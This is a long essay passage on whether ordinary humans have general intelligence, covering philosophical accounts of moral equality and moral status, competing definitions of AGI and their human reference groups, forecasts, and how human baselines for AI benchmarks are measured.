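| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 | yes |
| (0.8, 0.7) | 1.13 | no |

The point in the third row is close to the edge and the one in the first row is at the centre, but both are equally inside. The democratising thesis similarly holds that people differ in general intelligence, as points differ in their distance from the centre, but that everyone above the threshold equally has it.

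The claim about general intelligence differs in content from the claim about moral equality. Rawls's range property is moral personality, which is the capacity for a conception of one's own good, expressed in a plan of life, and for a sense of justice, meaning a desire to act on fair principles. Moral personality takes some general intelligence, because a person has to understand what a fair arrangement is. But someone who is poor at mathematics can be scrupulously fair, and someone brilliant may not care about fairness. An argument from general intelligence to equal rights therefore requires a further premise about morality.

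Rawls says that the required minimum is not at all demanding and that the overwhelming majority of people meet it. Someone with an exceptional sense of justice might make a better judge and earn the rewards of that office, but would have no greater claim to basic liberties. He includes infants, because for him the capacity counts even before it has developed. He leaves open whether moral personality is necessary for equal justice or merely sufficient. If it is only sufficient, his theory does not exclude people who lack it, but it does not explain why they have equal rights. He admits that people permanently deprived of moral personality "may present a difficulty", but he does not try to solve it.

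He considered an alternative that doesn't depend on natural capacities. On this view, equality means only that we must treat people alike unless there is a reason not to. He rejected it because it places no limit on what counts as a reason. Defenders of a caste system also had reasons for treating people differently, and applied their rules consistently.

### Why should the edge matter more than the distance?

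Arneson accepts that range properties exist and that Rawls has picked out roughly the right capacities. He objects that Rawls gives no good reason to ignore how much of those capacities a person has. Suppose someone claimed that everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen because height determines moral status. If height is what matters, a person who is seven feet tall should presumably rank above one who is six feet one. Likewise, if the ability to reason about justice raises humans above other animals, people who reason better should apparently rank above those who reason worse.

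Arneson calls this the Singer Problem, after Peter Singer, a philosopher who used it to question the special status of humans. It arises for anyone who believes both that humans rank above animals because of their mental capacities and that all humans rank equally despite differences in those capacities. Allowing a wide grey area between beings that are clearly persons and beings that clearly are not does not solve the problem, because we would still have to explain why large differences among those above the grey area do not affect their rank.

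Arneson also looks for a capacity that has no degrees. Immanuel Kant, who said that reading Rousseau had cured him of despising people who knew nothing, based human dignity on the power to set oneself ends and judge them morally. The power to set ends may be a capacity without degrees. Arneson imagines a creature that sets an end only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the end is to have lunch immediately. Nobody would think it a person for that reason. We are impressed by the ability to choose sensible ends and weigh complicated reasons, which some people do better than others. He argues that even the ability to try to do right probably varies.

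Rawls can partly reply that once we know the purpose of a threshold, we can often see why differences above it don't matter. A driving test, for example, is meant to keep incompetent drivers off the road, so everyone who passes may drive on the same roads, and a racing driver gets no extra right of way. The purpose of Rawls's threshold is to find fair terms for people who can keep to them, and he summarises the result by saying that those who can give justice are owed it. He thinks it seems natural to count differences above the threshold only if one wants to maximise something, such as total happiness, because a more capable person may then produce more of it. This is a good reply for someone who already sees justice as fair terms of cooperation, but others can still ask why people who cooperate more reliably should not get better terms.

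The political philosopher Ian Carter, in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), gives a different reason for ignoring the differences. He argues that respecting people means treating them as opaque, paying attention only to their outward features as agents and not looking inside at how capable they are. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated people should have extra votes, which would require the state to grade its citizens' minds. Giving every adult a single vote avoids this.

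Carter (2021) stresses in *Basic Equality Revisited* that people have the underlying capacities in different degrees and also have the range property. There can be moral reasons to consider only the range property when we decide on someone's status. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) addresses the worry that this would forbid the judgements people make of one another every day. One answer is to require opacity only of the state. Another is to require it of individuals too, but only towards the most basic capacities for agency. An employer could then test an applicant's arithmetic without judging her fitness to run her own life.

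Opacity fits many ordinary ideas of respect, since it is insulting for officials to assess whether someone is clever enough to marry or vote. But we have to assess people's abilities at least once to find out whether they reach the threshold. Carter also has to explain why people above it deserve opacity. If they deserve it because they are equals, opacity cannot be what makes them equals. His account is therefore better at describing how people who believe in equality should treat one another than at giving reasons to believe in it.

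Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, also defends range properties in his lectures *One Another's Equals*. He has compared having one to being inside a legal border. A town just inside the border is under the same laws as a town in the middle of the country, and the border matters because of the law that applies within it. Similarly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *A load-bearing idea*, Waldron holds that it is not enough to find some property all humans share. Equality affects every part of morality, so the property must approach "momentous significance". The candidates he examines, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Looking for a range property*, are people's vulnerability to one another (from Hobbes), moral capacities (from Kant) and a sense of justice (from Rawls).

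This rules out height, and it explains why being a person could matter more than most differences between persons. The ability to reason about right and wrong makes someone answerable to others, and reasoning a little better does not make them answerable in a new way. But Arneson could reply that a momentous capacity might also matter more in someone who has more of it.

Waldron also asks us to look at whole lives. The University of Edinburgh's *Hard and heart-breaking cases* summarises a lecture in which he points out that people pass through infancy, childhood, adulthood and old age, and that illness, dementia or profound disability can affect anyone. The whole life of a newborn or a person with dementia normally includes years of reasoning, so this argument covers them better than it covers somebody whose disability prevents reasoning from birth to death. Waldron still includes such people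 as equals. In NYU Law's *What Makes Us Equal?*, he says it is a "terrible mistake" to think that nothing distinguishes them morally from higher animals.

### Equality without intelligence

The difficulties above arise from making moral status rise with some mental capacity, and basing equality on something else avoids them. Singer bases it on interests. A being has interests if it can have experiences, because only then can things go well or badly for it. Similar interests count equally, whoever has them. A rat's toothache is as bad as a child's if it hurts as much, and a professor's headache counts for no more than an equally painful headache in someone who cannot read.

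In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer quotes an 1809 letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote of Black people that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". Jefferson added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him the master of other people. Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people, but his argument is sound. It does not depend on people being equally intelligent, so a finding that they differ cannot refute it.

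However, intelligence can still matter because it can affect a being's interests. Singer allows that humans often have richer interests than other animals, so a child's interest in learning arithmetic may outweigh anything a rat wants. Arneson replies that a creative genius may likewise have richer interests than an average person. The difference may be small if pleasure is all that matters, but if great intellectual achievements matter far more than ordinary satisfactions, the genius's interests could outweigh almost everyone else's. Singer also thinks that beings who see themselves as having a future have a stronger interest in staying alive. His principle therefore gives equal weight to equal pain in all humans who can feel it, but it does not protect them all equally against death.

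Kittay (2005), in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood*, argues against McMahan that what makes someone a person in the moral sense includes their relationships as well as what goes on in their own mind. A woman with a profound disability is somebody's daughter, and people care for her and respond to her. She may also give and receive affection. In an earlier book, Kittay treated the capacity to give and receive love as a ground of moral status. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities clearly have this capacity, and it depends little on the ability to solve problems.

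Relationships explain very well why parents owe their child special care, but they don't as easily explain what strangers owe the child, or what anyone owes a person whose relatives are dead or cruel. If moral status depended on being loved, a neglected person would have less of it than a cherished one, and a pet might have more than either. Basing status on the capacity for love avoids this problem, but that capacity also comes in degrees, some people may lack it, and dogs seem to have some of it. Kittay's arguments are strongest as a warning that philosophers have looked only at intellect when asking what is valuable in a human life.

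The view closest to common sense is that every human being has full moral status because they are human. Belonging to the species has no degrees, and it includes newborns, people with dementia and people with profound disabilities, whatever their abilities. Robert Nozick suggested in 1983 that each species of persons might be entitled to favour its own members, much as parents favour their children. Arneson answers that a permission to be partial would not be enough, because a person who chose not to favour disabled humans would then do nothing wrong. A duty to be partial has the strange result that a Martian who saved ten ordinary humans instead of one Martian with dementia would be acting wrongly.

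McMahan, like his students, thinks our moral status comes from our psychological capacities, not our species. When he asks students why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel, they mention self-awareness, planning, language and knowing right from wrong, and he cannot recall any who mentioned being human. In *Challenges to Human Equality*, he argues that anyone who believes that all humans, and only humans, are equals has to explain what morally important difference separates every human from every other animal, and how all humans can be equals even though some have capacities no higher than those of certain animals.

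His own view meets neither demand, and he accepts that the capacities of people with the most severe cognitive limitations do not give them the same status as other humans. He wants to narrow the gap mainly by treating animals much better. Most people still find the conclusion abhorrent, since it removes a reason for protecting these people from, for example, dangerous medical experiments that we permit on apes. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue from this reaction that we are more certain that all humans are equal than we are of any premise used to deny it, so we should conclude that one of the premises is false even if we cannot tell which.

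That is reasonable as a rule of conduct, because the risk of wronging somebody is great and the theories are uncertain. It is weaker as evidence, since people were once just as certain of hierarchies that almost everyone now rejects. Still, nobody in this debate bases equality on equal intelligence. Rawls, Carter and Waldron require only a minimum, and the others either require no general intelligence or deny that all humans are equal. If psychologists found that people differ twice as much as we thought, ordinary people would still have equal status under Rawls's theory as long as they were above the minimum.

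### A non-human at the ordinary human level

Two imaginary beings show how much these theories differ. One is an alien that reasons, feels and keeps its agreements. The other is a machine that solves problems as well as an ordinary adult but has no experiences.

| Basis of moral status | The alien | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Moral personality (Rawls) | equal justice | equal justice only if it can have a good of its own and a sense of justice |
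| Interests (Singer) | equal weight for similar interests | nothing for its own sake, because it has no interests |
| Psychological capacities (McMahan) | the same status as a human with similar capacities | depends on whether capacities count without experience |
| Relationships of care (Kittay) | depends on the ties it can form | depends on whether human attachment to it is enough |
| Human species | nothing on this basis | nothing on this basis |

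The last row is the main reason to doubt that full moral status depends on species alone. Arneson imagines aliens that look like green slime but turn out to be rational and self-governing, and he thinks we would have to include them in our moral principles. If so, being human cannot be necessary for full moral status. It might still be sufficient, since a person can consistently hold that all humans are equals because they are human and that rational aliens are their equals for another reason.

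McMahan imagines that gene therapy gives a chimpanzee the mind of a human child, and that a brain injury later returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. The animal has lost a great deal, and most people would call that a misfortune. But if how well off it is depends on what is normal for its species, it has lost nothing that a chimpanzee should have. The example suggests that at least some of what we owe a being depends on its own mind, regardless of what is typical of its species.

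Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky apply the same reasoning to machines in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They argue that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, it doesn't matter morally whether they run on silicon or neurons. The argument requires both conditions. They distinguish sentience, the capacity to feel, from sapience, a set of capacities connected with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. A test of general intelligence covers only part of sapience, so passing it would not settle whether a machine is sentient.

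In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI system deserves the same moral consideration as a human unless there is a relevant difference between them. They argue that being artificial is not a relevant difference, though having no experiences might well be. They also think that people who made a machine with a mind like ours would have special obligations to it, much as parents do to a child, because they would be responsible for its existence and largely for its character.

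Some philosophers think a being could matter morally without consciousness. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat robust agency, which includes setting and revising one's own goals, as a possible second route to moral status. If it is one, an intelligent machine might have moral status even if it felt nothing. This idea is much more disputed than the moral status of beings that can suffer, and the machine's status would still depend on what kind of agent it was. Singer would reject the idea because he thinks nothing can be good or bad for a being without experiences.

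Matching ordinary people on cognitive tasks would therefore not settle a machine's moral status under any of the theories in the table. Asking the machine about its feelings would not settle it either, because a language model has learned from people's descriptions of pain, fear and hope and could produce convincing ones whether or not it felt anything. A newborn cannot describe what it feels, but its cries, its reactions to injury and the similarity of its nervous system to ours are good evidence that it feels pain.

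## Which human should a machine be compared with?

Anyone who defines AGI by comparing machines with people has to choose which people to use. The choices range from a mediocre businessman to Einstein. According to Andrew Hodges's biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983), Turing announced in the Bell Labs cafeteria in 1943 that he did not want to build a powerful brain, "just a mediocre brain", something like the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, the laboratory's parent company. The remark was a joke about businessmen and not a definition, but it suggests that Turing did not think a machine had to be a genius to count as a success.

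In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defined human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average human, and used the term AI+ for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a more demanding standard than Chalmers's human-level AI. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

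The name AGI became popular before anyone had settled what it meant. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, the company's co-founder Shane Legg recalls suggesting the name for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He meant it to describe a field of study, the attempt to build machines as versatile as people. Once others began to ask when AGI would arrive, they needed a threshold for it, and people proposed different ones.

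Researchers at Google DeepMind alone have used at least four standards of comparison. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rank systems on a series of levels. They think most earlier ideas of AGI best match the level they call Competent AGI, at which a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Legg separates minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive things people can typically do, from full AGI, which covers everything human minds have achieved. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, use the median human. Hassabis, who runs the company, requires a machine to have all human capabilities.

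The last column of the table below estimates whether most people could do what each definition requires of a machine.

| Threshold | Reference group | Breadth required | Would most people pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1943 | a "mediocre brain" | not stated | yes |
| Chalmers, 2010 | an average human | intelligence as a whole | about half would |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | humans, without saying which | most economically valuable work | nobody would |
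| Morris and colleagues, 2023 (Competent AGI) | the median adult who has the skill | most cognitive tasks | no |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | a well-educated adult | ten broad abilities | no |
| Legg, 2025 (minimal AGI) | typical people | all the cognitive tasks people can typically do | yes in intention, perhaps not in practice |
| Legg, 2025 (full AGI) | the most gifted people | everything human minds can do | nobody would |
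| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | the median human | most cognitive tasks | about half would |
| Hassabis, 2026 | the most gifted people | all human capabilities, including physical ones | nobody would |

### Medians that most people would miss

A definition can mention the median or the typical person and still exclude most people. Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, for example, they count only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible for judging how well a machine does a job, but it raises the threshold steeply for rare skills. Suppose that a share *s* of adults have a skill, and that everyone without it does worse than everyone with it. The median skilled adult then does better than this share of all adults:

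1 − *s* / 2

If 90 percent of adults have a skill, the median adult among them is better at it than 55 percent of all adults. If 10 percent have it, the figure is 95 percent, and if 1 percent have it, 99.5 percent. A machine that matched the median skilled adult in hundreds of uncommon skills would outclass any single person.

Genewein and colleagues treat their threshold as the same as Competent AGI, but the two differ greatly when a skill is rare. The median human cannot interpret between Mandarin and English, while the median person with that skill can do it reasonably well. They also suggest that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would be a form of superintelligence. So a machine could be superintelligent by their definition while Hassabis, who works at the same company, still denied that it was AGI.

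Even leaving rare skills aside, few people are at least average at everything. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems on each with adults who have finished upper secondary school. It says that a system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the people in the sample, which is true of each faculty separately. But if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, about one person in 11 would be. Most people would fall short on at least one faculty, so a system that just reached the median on all of them would have much more even abilities than a typical person.

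Legg's test for minimal AGI is harder still. He would first give the machine a large collection of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and it would have to pass every one. A team would then spend a month or two, or longer, looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. If they found one, the machine would fail.

Few humans would pass this test. Suppose that 99 percent of adults can do each of 100 tasks, and that failing one task makes a person no more likely to fail another. Only about 37 percent of adults would then pass all 100, and with 1,000 tasks about one in 23,000 would. In reality, people who fail one task are more likely to fail others, so more would pass them all. But a team with months to study one healthy adult would surely find some weakness, such as a poor sense of direction or trouble recognising faces. Legg chose a low threshold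 to avoid requiring things that many people cannot do, but his test still requires them.

He has a reason to be stricter with a machine. We know from experience that someone who gets lost easily can still hold a job and bring up children, but when a machine fails at something easy, we do not know what else it will get wrong. A fairer version of the test would allow the machine as many odd gaps in ability as an ordinary person, as long as none of them stopped it from learning or coping with new problems.

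Hendrycks and colleagues openly choose a group above the average. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) cites census figures that put the share of Americans aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree at 37 percent in 2022. If "well-educated" means having a degree, most adults in one of the world's richest countries fall outside the reference group. Hendrycks and colleagues rule out the composite human, but their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a particular pose in ancient sculpture. A chemist, a political scientist and an art historian could together answer all three, but few graduates could do so alone. A system must solve every kind of task on the list to score 100 percent, their mark for AGI, so in practice the standard is well above what most well-educated adults could reach.

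### The case for the ordinary person

The LessWrong poster who objected in 2025 to definitions that exclude most humans proposed three levels of AGI instead:

- Baby AGI can solve new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if it is below average.
- Weak AGI reasons as well as people do, but may lack such things as long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning.
- Strong AGI can do everything the average person can do on a computer.

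The poster reserved "superintelligence" for machines that match or exceed the best humans. The poster's main argument, like Chen and colleagues', was about definitions. The poster also thought modest milestones give better warning, because if the first named milestone is far off, the public can ignore how fast machines are improving until a very powerful one exists.

The argument about words is strong against definitions that nobody meets, but it helps less in choosing among lower thresholds. The poster did not say whether a general intelligence must do every cognitive task an average person can do or only reason as well as an average person. *General intelligence* describes a mind that might fall below both standards and still be general. Evolution gave humans special support for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, and a machine without that support might be weaker than a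 human overall but much more general than a chimpanzee. On that view, the ordinary human level is enough for general intelligence but not necessary.

The argument about warnings depends on how people would react if a company announced AGI and daily life went on as before. They might take later warnings less seriously. Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionise the world, because the typical person is not going to invent the successor to quantum theory. He values it as a historical marker, the point at which machines belong in roughly the same category as human minds.

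The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked this threshold in 2023, after Legg wrote on X that some people now wanted to set the bar for AGI so high that most humans would not meet it. Marcus compared Legg's standard to lowering a basketball hoop from ten feet to seven. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, he argued, but nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average person. He expects an AGI to do what its users ask, and to recognize and decline what it cannot do. He also accused Legg of moving the goalposts, but Morris and colleagues, again including Legg, trace Legg's definition, which is based on what people can typically do, to his work in the 2000s.

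Marcus is right that we want tools to be reliable, but an accountant who sometimes makes mistakes still has general intelligence, which even a flawless calculator lacks. A buyer can therefore insist on reliability without raising the threshold for general intelligence. Marcus's point about benchmarks is stronger. A machine may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in the text it learned from. Beating untrained people on such a test shows little about how it would cope with unfamiliar problems, and he thinks "general" should mean being able to cope with those.

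### One brain design, three thresholds

In the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and added that he meant all. In his view, the system must be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new kind of art, as Picasso and Mozart did, rather than just solve a hard equation. He also wants it to control a body as well as elite athletes do.

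Kantrowitz suggested that most people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done these things, which shows that they are possible, though rare, with the architecture of the human brain. He would keep "superintelligence" for what no human can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. But his argument covers each ability only separately, and no one person has matched Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete. A machine that did would match a composite of several people rather than any individual, so his reason for not calling the system superintelligent does not apply.

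People also use the shared architecture of human brains to defend the ordinary threshold. In the LessWrong exchange about whether any humans have general intelligence, one participant argued that practically everyone's mind contains the same general algorithm. The two arguments start from the same premise:

1. Ordinary people and Einstein have brains of the same design.
2. For a defender of the ordinary threshold, this means that whatever made Einstein's mind general is in ordinary minds too. A machine that equals an ordinary person is therefore general.
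3. For Hassabis, it means that Einstein's work shows what the design can do. A machine as general as the human brain must therefore be able to do such work.

The argument for the ordinary threshold has a gap when we apply it to machines. If an ordinary person passes a reasoning test, we can assume that they can do much else, because we know what people with human brains are like. A machine with the same score has a different design and may lack those other abilities, so we can't rely on a short test in the same way. A defender of the argument can close the gap by testing the machine widely, on how well it learns as well as what it knows. But then the evidence that the person and the machine both have general intelligence comes from what they can do, and the argument no longer needs the premise about brains.

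Hassabis's argument does not distinguish between a design and a single mind built to that design. Einstein's success shows that a human brain can produce general relativity given the right person, education, friends and problem. More than 100 billion people have been born with brains of this design, and nearly all of them would have failed Hassabis's test. A single AI system's failure would therefore not show that its design is less powerful than ours. To compare the designs fairly, we would have to train many systems of the same design in many different ways and see whether any of them passed. If Hassabis is instead setting a threshold for a single system, he cannot justify it by pointing to the architecture that humans share, because people with that architecture fall below the threshold.

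He could reply that a company can run millions of copies of an AI system, so repeated failure would mean more than one person's failure does. That is fair, but a million copies that all learned the same things are less varied than a million people and may all get stuck at the same point.

Legg draws a more cautious conclusion from the same observation. He says that matching typical people would not show that we know all the "recipes and algorithms" behind extraordinary achievements. If so, Hassabis is right that a machine at the ordinary level might still lack something. But this is a reason to add a further level for exceptional achievement, as Legg does, not to deny that the machine, like the ordinary person, is general.

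Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, bases a third threshold on the design of the brain. In *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, he imagines a single AGI design, and says many copies of it could learn by themselves to do everything in the global economy. His model is the human brain, whose design has barely changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah. Many copies of it built the economy from nothing. He compares the machine with humanity as a whole, so one premise about brains now supports thresholds at the ordinary person, Einstein and the entire species. Which threshold applies depends on whether we are asking about one mind, the best mind of a kind, or everything that minds of that kind can do together.

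### Working out what one does not know

Byrnes's more important proposal is to judge whether an AI is an AGI by whether it can teach itself to do what it could not do before, however few skills it starts with. *Response to Blake Richards* gives the example of an AI that is asked to predict how a protein will fold and does not know how. If it were as general as a very competent human, it would download AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for this task. If AlphaFold did not exist, the AI would start reading papers and textbooks to invent it. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2024 FAQ, Byrnes wrote that ChatGPT was not a system of this kind.

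Suppose one machine has 1,000 skills and cannot learn another, while a second has ten and learns a new one every week. The first would do better today on almost any fixed list of tasks. The second would need 19 years to acquire as many skills, but it could start a new job next week and soon be useful at it. If general intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason and solve new problems, the second machine has more of it. People are more like the second machine, since they all begin with very few skills and learn the rest.

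This approach also avoids much of the trouble with rare skills. An ordinary adult who cannot interpret between Mandarin and English does not lack generality, because they could learn a language. The approach also addresses Marcus's worry about memorised tests, provided the problems are really new to the machine. Several people who disagree about the threshold agree on this approach. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that "general" means general learning, in any domain. Legg gives the example of someone who starts a job without knowing everything and has to learn over time.

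However, the ability to figure things out comes in degrees, so Byrnes still needs to say how hard the problem may be and how long the machine has to solve it. A team of specialists took years to build AlphaFold, and an ordinary person who read textbooks for the rest of their life would almost certainly not manage it alone. The LessWrong poster accepted Byrnes's idea of what AGI is about but objected that he sets the bar at genius level. The objection is fair for the AlphaFold example, but it doesn't undermine the idea itself. One could instead ask whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar card game in an evening, or an office job in the months a new employee would need. Most adults can do such things, and a machine that could do them across many domains would have the capacity that the democratising thesis attributes to ordinary people.

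### Does "human-level" have a meaning of its own?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for the right human to compare a machine with. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define anything. People differ in ability, culture, education and the tools they have, and nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the scores or how much time and help to allow. Even if people agreed on a typical human, he adds, humans are not general in any formal sense, because their abilities suit the environment they live in. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison.

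He also proves that a small change in the mix of tasks can change whether the same machine counts as AGI. Suppose that a machine counts as AGI if it succeeds on at least 90 percent of tasks, and that it solves 95 percent of written problems but only 20 percent of visual puzzles. If 5 percent of the tasks are visual puzzles and the rest are written problems, it succeeds on about 91 percent overall and passes. If 10 percent are visual puzzles, it succeeds on 87.5 percent and fails.

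This shows that anyone who calls a machine human-level has to say which tasks they mean and how much each counts. Once they have, the comparison can be true or false, just as "to the left" can be once we know where the speaker is standing. For example, a researcher could test whether a machine is "better than the median adult with a secondary education at learning a new card game". Majumdar himself says that claims about AGI are undefined only when they leave out such details. The democratising thesis also does not need humans to be general in his formal sense, which no finite mind could satisfy for every possible set of tasks.

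Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their technology and education improve, so a threshold based on human performance keeps moving. A machine could then lose its AGI status because schools got better. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligent machine on any task by first building one and then using it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold for AGI at the median individual performance of today's humans.

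Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object mainly to the effect on research, and less to the logic. They argue that because everyone uses the same term, people imagine that they share a goal. But definitions reflect different values, such as OpenAI's emphasis on economic value, and researchers mean different things by "general". Some mean that a system can do many tasks its makers chose in advance, and others that it could learn any task, which is close to Byrnes's distinction. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single goal of AGI with several specific ones. This would help a laboratory decide what to build, but it would not tell us whether a machine has the kind of intelligence ordinary people have, which is reasonable to want to know whatever laboratories aim for.

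Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he applied several families of definition to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological tests, levels of ability, and how efficiently a system learns did not, and economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He did the scoring alone, so others might reach different verdicts on particular definitions.

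He also wants to know who wrote a definition and who gains from it. A public authority should be wary of adopting a definition proposed by an interested party, though the party's interest doesn't make the definition false. Both sides of the dispute about thresholds make such accusations. Marcus feared that a low threshold would let big technology companies claim too early that they had achieved AGI, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become a marketing term. The LessWrong poster feared that high thresholds would hide how close dangerous machines were.

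### What the threshold does to forecasts

When someone expects AGI much later than Legg does, he often finds that they define it differently, and he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He also named 2028 as the likely year for AGI in an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

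Experts give later dates in surveys. Aguilera Briones cites a median date of 2047 for machines that could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The experts gave this a 10 percent chance of happening by 2027.

| Forecaster | What the machine must match or beat | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | typical people on cognitive tasks | 50 percent chance by 2028 |
| Legg | everything human minds can do | three to six years after minimal AGI |
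| Hassabis | all human capabilities, including physical ones | five to ten years from January 2026 |
| Experts in surveys (median) | human workers at every task, and at lower cost | 2047 |
| Experts in surveys (median) | human workers in every job (the full automation of labour) | 2116 |

Legg's forecast for minimal AGI is 19 years earlier than the experts' date for machines that do every task. The difference in threshold must explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Full AGI also sets a very high standard, because it includes what the very best people can do. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg would expect full AGI between 2031 and 2034, at least 13 years before the experts' date. The experts' standard is higher in one way, since "every task" includes physical work. But Hassabis also requires physical skill, and he still expects AGI between 2031 and 2036. Both men therefore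 seem to expect faster progress than the experts do.

The forecasts differ in other ways too. Legg and Hassabis lead an AI company, so they know more than most outsiders about what is coming, but also have an interest in seeming close to success. The surveys combine the opinions of many people, and the best-known surveys of AI researchers ask them to assume that science will continue without major disruption. The experts' standard also includes cost, while Legg was predicting ability alone. A machine might be able to do every task and still be more expensive than a worker.

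Wording alone can also move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites results in which the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could in principle do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Some respondents may have allowed time for employers to adopt the machines, but others probably found it harder to imagine machines doing every job than doing every task. To measure how much the threshold matters, a survey would have to ask the same people, at the same time and in the same words, about an ordinary adult, a skilled professional and the best in the world.

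## How is the ordinary human level measured?

Once researchers have chosen a reference group, they test a sample of its members. The sample's score is called a human baseline, and researchers use it to interpret a machine's score. The baseline depends on who the people are, how much they are paid for the test, what instructions they get and how long they have, so two careful teams can get different human levels from the same questions.

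### Finding people and testing them

Students and colleagues are the easiest people to recruit, followed by workers on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers not to test members of their own team and to prefer online workers who have done many earlier jobs well. It also suggests adding a few very easy questions to catch participants who are not paying attention. These precautions remove careless answers but leave a sample more diligent than the public.

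Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small trial run first, to see whether people understand the task, and a random question order for each person, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same questions. Pay can also affect the results, because a flat fee gives participants little reason to struggle with a hard question, and a bonus for each correct answer in a fixed-length session gives them a reason to skip it.

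The researchers then have to combine the answers. Suppose five people answer ten questions, each person scores 60 percent, and exactly three people get each question right. A majority vote would score 100 percent, and so would a rule that counts a question as solved if anybody solves it.

Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. If 60 percent of adults can solve a puzzle and a team tests ten adults, the share who succeed will typically differ from 60 percent by about 15 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 is about 0.15). With 1,000 adults, the difference will typically be about 1.5 points.

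Many published baselines omit details that readers need to judge them. Cowley and colleagues looked at studies behind claims that machines had outperformed people at language tasks. Some did not report how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied. A study that claimed better-than-human image classification had tested one person.

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI research in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the problems that such reviews have found to be widespread: researchers recruit small samples of whoever is easy to reach, give people and machines different questions, and do not report uncertainty.

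*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in their human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard and found that they gave many of the details it asks for inconsistently and omitted a few.

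### Laypeople and experts

Two well-known benchmarks show how much the result can depend on which people are tested. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and other researchers published in 2020, has questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and elementary mathematics. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question in both benchmarks has four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

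| Benchmark | People without the expertise | Experts | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5 percent | 89.8 percent (an estimate) | 43.9 percent (GPT-3) |
| GPQA | 34 percent | 65 percent | 39 percent (GPT-4) |

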